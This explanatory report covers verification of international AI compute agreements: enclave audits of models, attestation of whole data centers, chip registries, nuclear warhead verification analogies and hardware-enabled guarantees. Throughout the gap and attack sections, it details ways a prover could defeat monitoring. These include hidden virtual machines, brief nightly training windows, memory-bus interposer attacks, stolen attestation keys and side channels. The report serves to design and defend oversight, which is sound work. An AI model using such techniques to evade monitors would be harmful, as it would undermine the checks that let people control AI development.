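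3. A third enclave serves the model to users. Each answer comes with signed evidence that it came from the audited model.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues tested a small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarizing text, and responding to toxic messages. They also ran the same prompts on ordinary processors without an enclave, and on an Nvidia L40S GPU with the uncompressed model.

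| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary score (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. The enclave costs $5.80 against $0.12 for the GPU, about 48 times as much.

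Most of that gap comes from the lack of a GPU. Running in the enclave was only about 10% slower than running on the same four cores outside it, although the enclave needed a larger rented machine, which doubled the hourly price. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with GPU enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest that the extra cost has since fallen to a few percent on well-configured new chips.

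The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, while the full model answered 58.9%. An auditor who tested only a compressed version might therefore underestimate a model close to a capability limit. GPU enclaves could hold the full version of this model, but the largest models would still need several servers.

A good test result shows that one model meets the rule, but it does not prove that the laboratory has trained no others. The hash lets the verifier recognize the tested model wherever an enclave loads it.

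### Two ways to audit a whole data center

*Verification for International AI Governance* combines these pieces in a design for states. Its goal is *verifiable confidential computing*, in which nobody else can see what the prover computed, but the prover can later prove exactly and completely what it did. No existing system achieves this, according to the report, which proposes two ways to come close.

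Both use the prover's data center and a neutral one that the two states build and guard together. As it works, the prover's data center sends the verifier commitments to its programs, inputs and outputs. Later, the prover sends the underlying data, encrypted, to the neutral data center. An enclave there confirms that the data matches the commitments, runs the verifier's tests on it, and gives both sides the result.

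In the *on-chip* approach, the enclaves in the prover's AI chips make the commitments. Leading chips already have the necessary features, so states could adopt this approach quickly for much of the world's AI computing. In the *network* approach, special devices in the data center hash the traffic between groups of chips, so the commitments do not depend on the chips' reports. Somebody would first have to build these devices, and their cost and performance at scale are unknown. The two approaches could run side by side, and the prover would then have to defeat both the chips and the network devices in a consistent way to cheat unnoticed.

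A stricter version would lock a finished model until it passed the audit. The hardware would encrypt the model twice as it left the data center, once with each side's key, so neither side could use it alone. If the audit at the neutral site showed that the training had followed the rules, the verifier would release its key. The prover would have a strong reason to cooperate, because it would already have paid for the training. But a verifier acting in bad faith could hold up a legitimate model, so an agreement would need deadlines and a way to settle disputes.

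The design works only for rules that software can check. It also does not fully cover workloads that use the internet, because data can enter and leave through outside websites. This limit excludes much of what AI agents now do, unless the verifier accepts a weaker check on that work.

### Lucid Computing's product and testbed

Lucid Computing sells an early commercial version of some of these ideas. According to its *Private Alpha*, a customer can launch an AI model together with programs called auditors, which check requests for problems such as attempts to hijack the model or toxic content. According to the company's documentation, the software compares the auditors' findings with the customer's policy, makes a decision, and bundles the evidence with a hardware signature. Users and regulators can inspect the resulting "AI Passport".

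Lucid Computing's *Confidential Computing & TEEs* lists Intel, AMD and Amazon enclaves among the supported hardware. The passport documents how one service handles requests, so to show that a company was not training a prohibited model, the verifier would also need evidence about all of the company's other chips.

Lucid Computing's testbed is closer to that task. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first version with two servers of eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute. The testbed tests three claims: where the chips are, what they are used for, and which model they have loaded. Attestation by the processors and GPUs covers the loaded model. For location and use, an added circuit board checks the server's firmware before the server starts and signs power readings, and a programmable network card monitors and limits traffic. Another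 machine compares all these signals with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues receipts, each linked by a hash to the previous one.

The institute's team will try to fake attestations, falsify power readings and hide traffic, and Lucid will not see the team's test plan in advance. One target for the 18-month project is to estimate the amount of computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. That would be useful on 16 GPUs, but at a company with 100,000, the same error could hide the use of 10,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Lucid says the system is not "treaty-grade" and that nobody has worked out how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

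## Check what an enclave audit leaves out

Even if every server in a data center returns a valid attestation report, the inspector still has to find out whether the reports cover everything that matters and whether the prover, which keeps the servers in its own building, has tampered with them.

| Gap | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement omits a setting that changes the program's behavior | Servers with different settings give the same measurement | Measure the setting, or make the program reject unexpected values |
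| The approved program can train | It accepts new weights or code after it starts | Remove those functions |
| Nobody can trace the program to its source code | Independent builds have different hashes | Reproducible builds |
| A second virtual machine runs on the same server | The report covers fewer GPUs than the registry lists | Require one approved machine to hold all the GPUs |
| Some servers stop reporting, or never start | Missing or repeated chip identities, gaps in time | Account for every GPU's hours |
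| The prover has opened a server and stolen its key | Often none in the report | Guarded sites, memory checks, measurements from outside the chip |
| Someone infers secrets from timing or memory use | Usually none | Leak-resistant software, and totals instead of detailed readings |

### Settings that the measurement omits

WhatsApp's Private Inference uses AI to summarize users' encrypted messages inside enclaves, so that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, cannot read them. It runs on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, like many of the servers that an AI inspector would have to check. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe, as it reports in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

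Two of the problems let someone change what the enclave did without changing its measurement. The system loaded a configuration file after the processor had taken the measurement. A dishonest Meta employee could have used that file to load code that copied every message to another server. The measurement also omitted the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. Whoever controlled the hypervisor could have added fake devices to these tables and used them to read the enclave's memory. In both cases, users' phones would have accepted the attestation.

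The way phones checked the report had two other problems. They accepted the firmware version listed in the report, which compromised firmware could falsify, instead of the version in AMD's signed certificate. The report also contained no fresh random number, so someone who broke into one enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely on a fake server anywhere.

Meta now rejects dangerous settings, checks the signatures on the hardware tables at startup, reads the firmware version from AMD's certificate and ties each report to a single connection. Before the launch, it fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why in writing. Trail of Bits expects other enclave systems to contain similar flaws.

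In an AI agreement, the prover controls the settings, so it could use a gap like the unmeasured configuration file to load training code into an approved inference program without changing the measurement. An inspector can look for such gaps by changing one input at a time on a test server. Any file, setting or hardware table that alters the program's behavior should either change the measurement or stop the program from starting. Trail of Bits recommends testing with faulty components and malicious inputs, and thinks this would have caught many of WhatsApp's problems.

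The hash of a model's weights can also cover too little, as Gloria Z points out. If the hash covers the weights in order but omits the shape of the table that holds them, the same six weights have the same hash in two rows of three as in three rows of two, although the two tables perform different calculations. The hash therefore has to include the shape. The enclave also has to hash the weights that the GPUs will use, because software that hashes a model and then compresses it could change the model in between.

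### What the approved program can do

Even a program with no training code may be able to train a model. Many inference programs can load small sets of extra weights, called *adapters*, while they run, so that a company can offer each customer a specialized version of one model. A prover could train with evolution strategies, which need only forward passes, by loading many slightly different adapters instead of altered copies of the whole model. The approved program should therefore accept only adapters on the agreed list, or none.

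A flaw in the kernel could also let the operator switch off the program's checks after startup. Companies that sell private inference reduce this risk by removing the parts of the operating system that the program does not need. Gloria Z describes a system with only a kernel, a startup program and the application. It has no command shell, remote login or tool for installing software, so an operator has few ways to add code. The kernel has to stay because the GPU driver depends on it.

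Linking the measured program to its source code takes a build that others can reproduce exactly, but two builds of the same code often differ slightly, for example because a tool writes the current date into the file. Meta has made progress on letting outsiders reproduce its software, but Trail of Bits says full reproducibility remains difficult. A common substitute is to have a trusted service, such as GitHub Actions, build the program and sign a statement linking it to the source. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, so a Chinese inspector who accepted that statement would be relying on another American company. If the two states agree on a simple inference program, they can specify the hash of every tool and library used to build it, and each state can compile the program itself.

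AI companies may refuse to show rivals their inference code, which contains valuable techniques for running models cheaply. They could use a simpler program on the monitored chips and keep their own code private. The simpler program would be slower, but nobody has measured by how much for a frontier model.

### From one server to the whole site

An enclave cannot observe other enclaves on the same server. While an approved enclave is being audited, the prover's hypervisor could start a second virtual machine on that server, with a different model or no monitoring. The inspector would still receive a valid report from the approved enclave.

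Gloria Z gives a rough example of what could go unnoticed. In it, a data center has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and 1% of its capacity is unaccounted for. That 1% can do 10^17 FLOP per second, so it would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, 1% of the capacity would reach the limit in under 12 days at full speed.

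The share of a site's capacity that an inspector can miss therefore shrinks as the site grows. About 32 GPUs running at full speed need a year to do 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who wants a year's warning can miss 0.3% of the capacity of a site with 10,000 GPUs, but only 0.03% at a site with 100,000.

Nvidia's design makes a second virtual machine easier to detect. In its protected mode, each GPU belongs entirely to one virtual machine (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*), so a second machine on the same server would need its own GPUs to train anything large. If the registry lists eight GPUs for a server and the approved machine's report covers six, the other two are free for something else. To prevent this, the two sides can write the approved program so that it won't start unless it has all eight.

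To account for compute inside the site, the inspector then needs to know only which hours an approved machine held each GPU, and no longer has to estimate how hard the GPU was working. If the approved program cannot train and no other program can use the GPU, the prover gains nothing by leaving it half idle.

A site with 1,250 eight-GPU servers has 240,000 GPU-hours a day. Suppose approved machines held the GPUs for 236,400 hours, and inspectors confirm that servers unplugged for repair account for another 3,000. The remaining 600 hours equal 25 GPUs running all day. If the same gap appeared every day, those GPUs would need about 15 months to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP.

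Instead of hiding chips, a prover could use all of them for prohibited training for a short time each day. If the operator shut down every approved machine for about 14 minutes a night, or 1% of the day, and trained on all 10,000 GPUs, it would do as much work as 100 GPUs running all day, minus the time spent loading the model. Restarting an enclave gives it a new public key, so the inspector can see that a restart took place, and regular signed responses show how long the machine was down. The two sides could also agree to stagger restarts so that only a few servers are down at once.

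The inspector also has to count distinct chips, because one server might answer for another. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyzes the protocols that attach an attestation report to an encrypted connection and finds that an attacker can divert a connection meant for one server to another. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. WhatsApp's system was among those affected.

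*RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes an attack that requires the attestation key of just one machine, anywhere in the world. Inspectors can make a stolen key less useful by accepting only chips on the registry, each at its listed site. If they also checked location, they would notice when a chip registered in Virginia was used to attest for a server in Texas.

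### The owner can open the server

Chipmakers designed enclaves for cloud customers and did not promise that enclaves would stop someone who opens the server and attaches equipment to it. A cloud customer can rely on the provider's locks and guards to prevent this, but in an AI agreement the guards work for the prover, the party being checked.

Researchers have recently published four attacks that use a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory:

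| Attack | Cost of the device | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | An attacker can steal the keys that sign attestations for Intel's SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | An attacker can get into protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | An attacker can steal keys from fully updated Intel servers with modern memory, and forge reports |
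| DDRop (2026) | $159 | After a brief visit to the server, an attacker can forge measurements on Intel's TDX |

WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. The upper figure for WireTap is the top of the $50 to $1,000 range in Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), which covers both devices. KU Leuven says that someone with access to a server's motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could use Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

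Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report the most troubling results for AI verification in *TEE.fail*. They ran GPU work without any protection while passing Nvidia's attestation, and presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They also stole Intel keys from servers that Intel's system rated fully up to date, so an inspector who checked the firmware version would have found nothing wrong. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for this kind of attack cost about $170,000.

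A prover with one stolen key could sign reports for any number of imaginary servers unless the inspector checked the chips' identities against the registry. Even with that check, the prover would need only the keys of the servers it wanted to misuse. To misuse 1% of the capacity at a site with 1,250 servers, it would need the keys of about 13 servers, and it could use the same device on each in turn.

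*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that made the attacker's virtual machine report the measurement of a different, trusted one. In the same way, a server training a forbidden model could appear to be running the approved inference program. The attacker has to visit the server only once, to install a device, and does the rest in software.

Intel and AMD replied that their products' protections do not cover physical attacks. Intel did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalog of security flaws. It said that a stronger integrity setting on newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM, and that customers should understand how well a machine's owner protects it physically. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the position for newer memory, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*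 (2025) said AMD planned no fix. The companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that Intel's stronger setting does not prevent them from forging a measurement.

Nvidia's position was less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against devices that tap memory connections among the company's goals, but excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". Two months later, the TEE.fail attack got past Nvidia's attestation by targeting the CPU that the GPU depends on.

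A repair will take new hardware, because Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Earlier enclaves on personal computers had stronger encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. Server versions protect up to a terabyte, and the researchers say more research is needed to combine that capacity with the older guarantees. Chipmakers do release updates against some physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announced updates against one that the company considered out of scope.

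Some attacks need only software. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on one called Fabricked, which let a dishonest cloud operator read protected memory and forge AMD attestation reports. AMD issued fixes, so inspectors can reject reports from servers with older firmware.

### Guards and memory checks

Since TEE.fail, some operators of enclave networks now check that a machine is in a secure data center, or accept only listed processors in places they trust. An AI agreement could use such a list, but the prover's own data center would not be a trusted place, so inspectors would have to seal the servers, watch them with cameras and keep their own people on site. Baker and colleagues include tamper-proof server enclosures in their plans, which they say still need to be designed and manufactured.

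Servers also need guarding before they reach the site. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could plant a device during shipping, or that a government could compel access. Their device takes minutes to install, so someone could fit one and remove it between annual inspections. TEE.fail's equipment slowed the memory, which an inspector might notice, but DDRop's runs at full speed. A government that controls a chipmaker may not need a device, because the chipmaker issues the keys.

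Inspectors can also check what is in a GPU's memory without relying on a signed report. In the *memory residency challenge* that Gloria Z describes, the inspector asks for a quick calculation on weights that should already be on the GPU. The answer arrives late if the GPU has to fetch them from elsewhere. A stolen attestation key does not help the prover pass this test.

Another GPU with the same weights might answer for the one being tested, so the inspector should challenge all the GPUs at once. The test also confirms only that the approved model is present. If the model fills 70 gigabytes of a GPU with 80, the prover could use the remaining 10 for something else, and the inspector would have to fill or wipe that space to rule this out.

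Power readings, network traffic and reruns of sampled work provide further evidence. This evidence matters most for the 13 servers in the earlier example, whose forged reports could look perfect. To pass as inference servers, the servers would also need believable power use and traffic, and their answers would have to match when someone reran the work.

### Side channels

A *side channel* is an unintended path through which information leaks, such as the time a calculation takes or an enclave's pattern of memory use, which encryption does not hide. In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft used a side channel to extract a model's weights, according to a timeline of enclave flaws by Unmitigated Risk.

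Newer enclaves also leak data. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers who say that a dishonest cloud host can infer sensitive data from protected virtual machines. It says programmers can prevent this by following Intel's guidance to write software whose memory use does not depend on the secret data. AMD's *SNPeek* says that the leaks in a similar study were already known and not covered by AMD's promises, and points to new features on AMD's Zen 5 processors. GPUs add other leaks. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's software encrypts the messages it sends to the GPU but leaves some information about the message queue unencrypted.

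These leaks can hurt either side. If the verifier runs secret tests on the prover's server, the prover might infer what they are and prepare for them. If the prover sends its model to a neutral data center, someone there working for the verifier might learn about the model's design.

The verifier's own instruments can also be side channels. Performance counters, which record how much work a chip does, would help the verifier compare declared work with actual activity. But Gloria Z notes that researchers have used such counters on AMD processors to extract secrets from enclaves. Nvidia disables its GPUs' counters in the full protected mode for this reason. It also offers a development mode that keeps the encryption and leaves the counters on. An agreement could require that mode, but the prover would give up some secrecy.

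The two sides could limit the leak by agreeing on how much detail the verifier receives. Second-by-second readings from each GPU might reveal the size of a model or the number of customers using it. A daily total for a building would reveal far less, but the total would barely change if the lab hid 14 minutes of training. A program in a jointly guarded enclave could read the detailed figures and release only the daily total and an alarm for any GPU whose activity did not match its declared work.

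## Decide whose hardware both sides can trust

Even if guards stop the prover from opening its servers, the verifier still has to trust the company that made the chips. A Chinese inspector who reads an attestation report from an Intel or Nvidia chip is relying on a company that has to obey American law. An American inspector would have the same concern about Beijing if the report came from a Huawei chip. Nuclear arms control ran into this problem decades ago, with much simpler equipment.

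### Check a warhead without learning its design

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count. Inspectors sometimes measured radiation too. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, so inspectors told the two apart by their neutrons (Help Net Security, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*).

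A treaty on dismantling warheads would need a more revealing measurement, because a country could hand over dummies and keep the real weapons. A detector can identify a warhead by its radiation, but the full reading also reveals how much plutonium or uranium is inside and how the parts fit together.

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this with an *information barrier*, a device that takes the full measurement, keeps it inside and shows only a pass or a fail. They call the prover the *host* and the verifier the *inspector*. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes the two sides' opposite worries about the device. The host fears that it will leak the measurement through a hidden channel or a malfunction. The inspector fears that a hidden switch will make it show "pass" for a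 dummy warhead. The inspector may want to take the device apart afterward to look for such a switch, but the host won't want to give a foreigner a machine that has just measured a warhead.

Random selection helps inspectors guard against tampering by the host. The host supplies many copies of an instrument, and the inspector chooses which to use and which to take home for testing. If the host tampers with only a few copies, the inspector may not use any of them. If it tampers with all of them, the inspector will take home a tampered copy to examine. Random selection can also help with the warhead used as a reference. Many systems compare each object with a *template*, the measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. If inspectors randomly pick that warhead from missiles on active duty, it is unlikely to be a dummy, because a country that put dummies on its missiles would be disarming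 itself.

Several governments have built prototype devices for nuclear verification. One American design, meant for an initiative with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. Britain and Norway started a joint project in 2007. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the United States has used a template system at its Pantex weapons plant since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium parts in sealed containers. But one government owns both the parts and the detector there. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that after thirty years of work, nobody had demonstrated a device that a host and an inspector would both accept.

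### A detector built from old parts

Researchers at Princeton University tried to win trust with a design that outsiders could examine. *Information barrier experimental*, which describes their first version, notes that designers of earlier prototypes typically did not publish them in detail. Parts for the device, known as IBX, cost $700, according to *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, 2016). Its software was open, but it ran Linux on a modern circuit board whose maker kept some of the design secret.

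IBX II, a warhead detector, uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have photographed the chip and mapped its whole circuit. The processor was designed in the 1970s, about forty years before IBX II, so the chip's engineers could hardly have planted a backdoor to defeat the detector.

IBX II sorts gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the count in each with the template. For each band, it squares the difference and divides by the template's count, and then it adds up the 12 results. If the template has 10,000 counts in a band and IBX II measures 11,000, that band contributes 1,000² / 10,000 = 100, which is enough by itself to reach the researchers' limit for a fail. The researchers used a cobalt source to represent a genuine warhead, and the same source plus a little cesium to represent a fake. They measured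 each 150 times, for two to three minutes at a time, and the results for the two were clearly distinct.

The device still has to store a secret template, and somebody has to confirm that its old chips really are old. Kütt and Glaser planned to study X-ray microscopy as a way to confirm this.

### Tests that never record the secret

Another approach avoids collecting the secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed it in 2014, based on the idea of a zero-knowledge proof. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a small version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They fired neutrons through an object into detectors filled with a gel-like liquid, in which passing neutrons leave bubbles that a person can count without electronics.

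Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to some neutrons. Suppose both sides agree that every detector should end with 1,200 bubbles. If the real warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles in one detector, the host preloads that detector with 500. When the inspected object is genuine, every detector ends at about 1,200, and the inspector learns nothing about the warhead. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to make 800, that detector ends at about 1,300. The excess of 100 is nearly three times the normal random variation of about 35.

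A host with a fake warhead could preload the detectors to match it, so the inspector randomly assigns the sets of detectors to the reference warhead and the other objects. Suppose a host presents one real reference and nine fakes, with nine sets of detectors preloaded to match the fakes. The one set that matches the reference has a 10% chance of being assigned to it. If the inspector misses a mismatch one time in ten, the host escapes detection with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second independent round cuts this to under 4%.

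Philippe and colleagues tested patterns of aluminum and steel cubes, using no nuclear material. The matching pattern gave a flat result, as intended. The test clearly exposed three of four fakes but was less decisive for the fourth, in which the researchers had replaced only one steel cube with an aluminum one. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, by the method's inventors Glaser, Barak and Goldston, states that a practical system remains to be demonstrated.

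*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes another method. According to MIT News, two 21-second measurements of a simulated Soviet warhead would detect a set of standard fakes with a probability above 99.9%. However, the comparison is only reliable if the reference warhead is authentic. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) leaves open how to establish this, because the full answer depends on classified records of who has handled the warhead.

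In 2026, Kowitt and colleagues made the measurement without any digital electronics. Their device has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough for an inspector to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 carry the raw signal. The device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium while showing only two counts. They concede that someone could still swap a part during manufacture or shipping, and they have not worked out how to certify the detector, cables and neutron source around the circuit.

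These experiments showed that two parties can compare objects without sharing the underlying measurement. No treaty has yet relied on any of these methods. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Why AI chips are harder

Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, roughly 19 million times as many as the 6502 processor. Modern AI models need its speed, so a simpler chip can't replace it. In an enclave audit, the prover's own chips do the measuring, so the verifier would have to rely on the hardware being inspected to report on itself.

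The chipmaker's keys are a weak point even if every chip works as designed. Nvidia, Intel and AMD sign the certificates that identify their processors as genuine. Anyone who controlled those signing keys could certify a key that exists only on an ordinary computer. That computer could then send valid attestation reports while the real servers trained a prohibited model, and nobody would have to open a server. The chip registry would not expose the fraud if the chipmaker had supplied its entries. Chipmakers also sign the firmware their chips accept, so a dishonest one could install firmware that copies a customer's secrets.

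A government may be able to order a company in its territory to do either of these things and keep it secret. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to report their location, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them off remotely. Nvidia's denial did not settle the matter, because Chinese engineers cannot read most of its firmware.

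A factory could also alter a chip without its designer's knowledge. Manufacturers add traces of other elements, called *dopants*, to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. Cankaya cites researchers who created a hidden flaw by changing only the dopants. Because this added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. If such a flaw made a chip's random numbers predictable, anyone who knew about it could guess the chip's encryption keys.

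O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that as chips grow more complex, it becomes harder for an attacker to find the right place to interfere and for an inspector to find the interference. This favors a government that has the chip's design and can work inside the factory.

### Build the guarantees into new chips

In 2025, ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports that propose adding purpose-built security hardware, called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* or FlexHEG, to AI chips. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small computer called a *guarantee processor*, which can read the data going in and out of the chip. The processors could together check whether a rule was followed and sign a statement such as "this model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train" without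 giving the exact number. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an enclosure that would erase the chip's secret keys if someone opened it, and could also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

The processor could enforce rules as well as check them, for example by refusing to run a training job above a limit. It would then matter more who can change the rules. The reports suggest requiring several states to approve any update, so that no single government could use the system to switch off another's data centers. States could also leave out enforcement and use the chips only for verification.

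Physical protection is a difficult part of the plan. O'Gara and colleagues note that engineers developed much of today's tamper protection for low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts and must shed the heat. False alarms could also interrupt training runs. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 100,000 enclosures would have about 27 a day.

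Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that adding the hardware to leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a chipmaker started in December 2026, this would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. That may be optimistic for a strict agreement, because old chips could still be used to cheat. An old H100 is no longer competitive for training the best models, but it could help a cheater exceed a low limit such as the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, so verifiers would have to keep track of old chips too.

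The authors wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, so they also considered faster options. Engineers could replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, or put a guarantee processor in a spare slot. O'Gara and colleagues also favor such additions, because each year of delay adds more chips without the hardware. Software that runs in existing enclaves would be even faster. Petrie and Aarne think it might be enough for domestic regulation, but that a sophisticated prover with free access to the servers could probably defeat it.

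Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate a 1–2% increase in the cost of a data center, 5% if regulation demanded it, and 20% with support from the top. These are limits for designers to work within, not estimates of what the hardware would cost.

Both sides would still have to trust the new processor and its enclosure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting international staff in the factories and having inspectors test about one finished device in a thousand, picked at random. If a government slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). With 10,000 altered devices, the chance is above 99.9%, but with 100 it is under 10%. Sampling therefore works well against a large secret training run, which would need many altered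 devices, but badly against theft of a model, which may need only one. The calculation also assumes that the tests recognize every altered device they examine. If they recognized only one in ten, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall from 63% to about 10%. This is a serious concern because changes to a chip's dopants can be hard to detect.

If the two sides can't agree on one processor, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two, one from each bloc. Every output would pass through both, and the device would lock if they disagreed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Aarne and Petrie give a rise in overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost as an example of an acceptable price. But a bloc could program its processor to disagree on purpose and shut down its rival's data centers. A majority vote among three processors would prevent any one of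 them from doing this, if the blocs could find a third maker that both accepted.

### Publish the design

Some of the distrust comes from secrecy, and a government could reduce it by insisting on security hardware whose design anyone can study. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip, and Caliptra is an open-source block that chipmakers can build into larger processors. Both are meant to protect keys and check software as a machine starts up, as the closed security processor in an Nvidia GPU does. The FlexHEG reports propose extending an open design like these into a guarantee processor. Nvidia could then keep the design of the GPU itself private.

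Aarne and Petrie expect an open, patient review to produce safer hardware than companies do when rushing to release new chips. But reviewers can miss a well-hidden flaw. Cryptographers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two published cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. To make flaws harder to hide, Aarne and Petrie would require the designers to justify each choice to experts from the other side. If that were not enough, the two sides would design a new chip together from scratch.

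Publishing a design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors could scan random chips and compare them with the published design, but again this works only if the scan can detect the change. Petrie and Aarne suggest using *field-programmable gate arrays* (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner arranges after manufacture. A factory that wants to sabotage an FPGA doesn't know what each part will do, particularly if the two sides keep changing the arrangement.

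Using an existing open design saves work, but building it into a new AI chip still means waiting for the chipmaker's next major redesign. An open processor on a separate card could be ready sooner. The FlexHEG reports do not estimate what the review would cost, though Aarne and Petrie say the open projects run on small budgets that governments could easily increase.

### Let each side trust only its own devices

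Cankaya's working paper recommends largely giving up on a chip that two rival states can both trust. Its main evidence comes from nuclear verification, where researchers did not get beyond extremely simple custom chips in three decades, and there is still no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no hidden weaknesses. Cankaya adds that it takes years and expensive facilities to produce chips that even one country's security agencies consider safe.

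Under this proposal, taps on the data center's cables would supply records, which China would check on a Chinese device and the United States on an American one. Both devices would sit in a guarded room at the prover's site. Each side could see what the other's device was sending out, and a verdict would leave the room only if the devices agreed. Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics to protect its secrets or give it accurate results.

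The two sides would share only parts without electronics, such as an *optical splitter*, which is two glass fibers fused together so that light from one enters both. An inspector can check the splitter under a microscope, much as Kowitt and colleagues want inspectors to check resistors.

Cankaya wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system meets these requirements. The plan also depends on both sides being able to guard and inspect the site continuously, since a cable that bypassed the taps would defeat it.

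Countries that cannot make their own chips could rely on the American and Chinese devices together if they believed the two governments would not collude. Aarne and Petrie make this argument for their two-processor design.

| Approach | Time needed | Cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processors in new chips (FlexHEG) | 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chipmaker starts | Target of 1–2% of the data center, perhaps 5% under regulation | The enclosure resists a state, and inspectors can detect altered chips |
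| Open security designs | Up to four years to enter new AI chips, possibly less on a separate card | No estimate for the review | Reviewers find hidden flaws, and the factory builds what the designers published |
| Separate devices that check each other | Target of weeks or months | Target below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% | Each side can secure its own device, and guards prevent any bypass |

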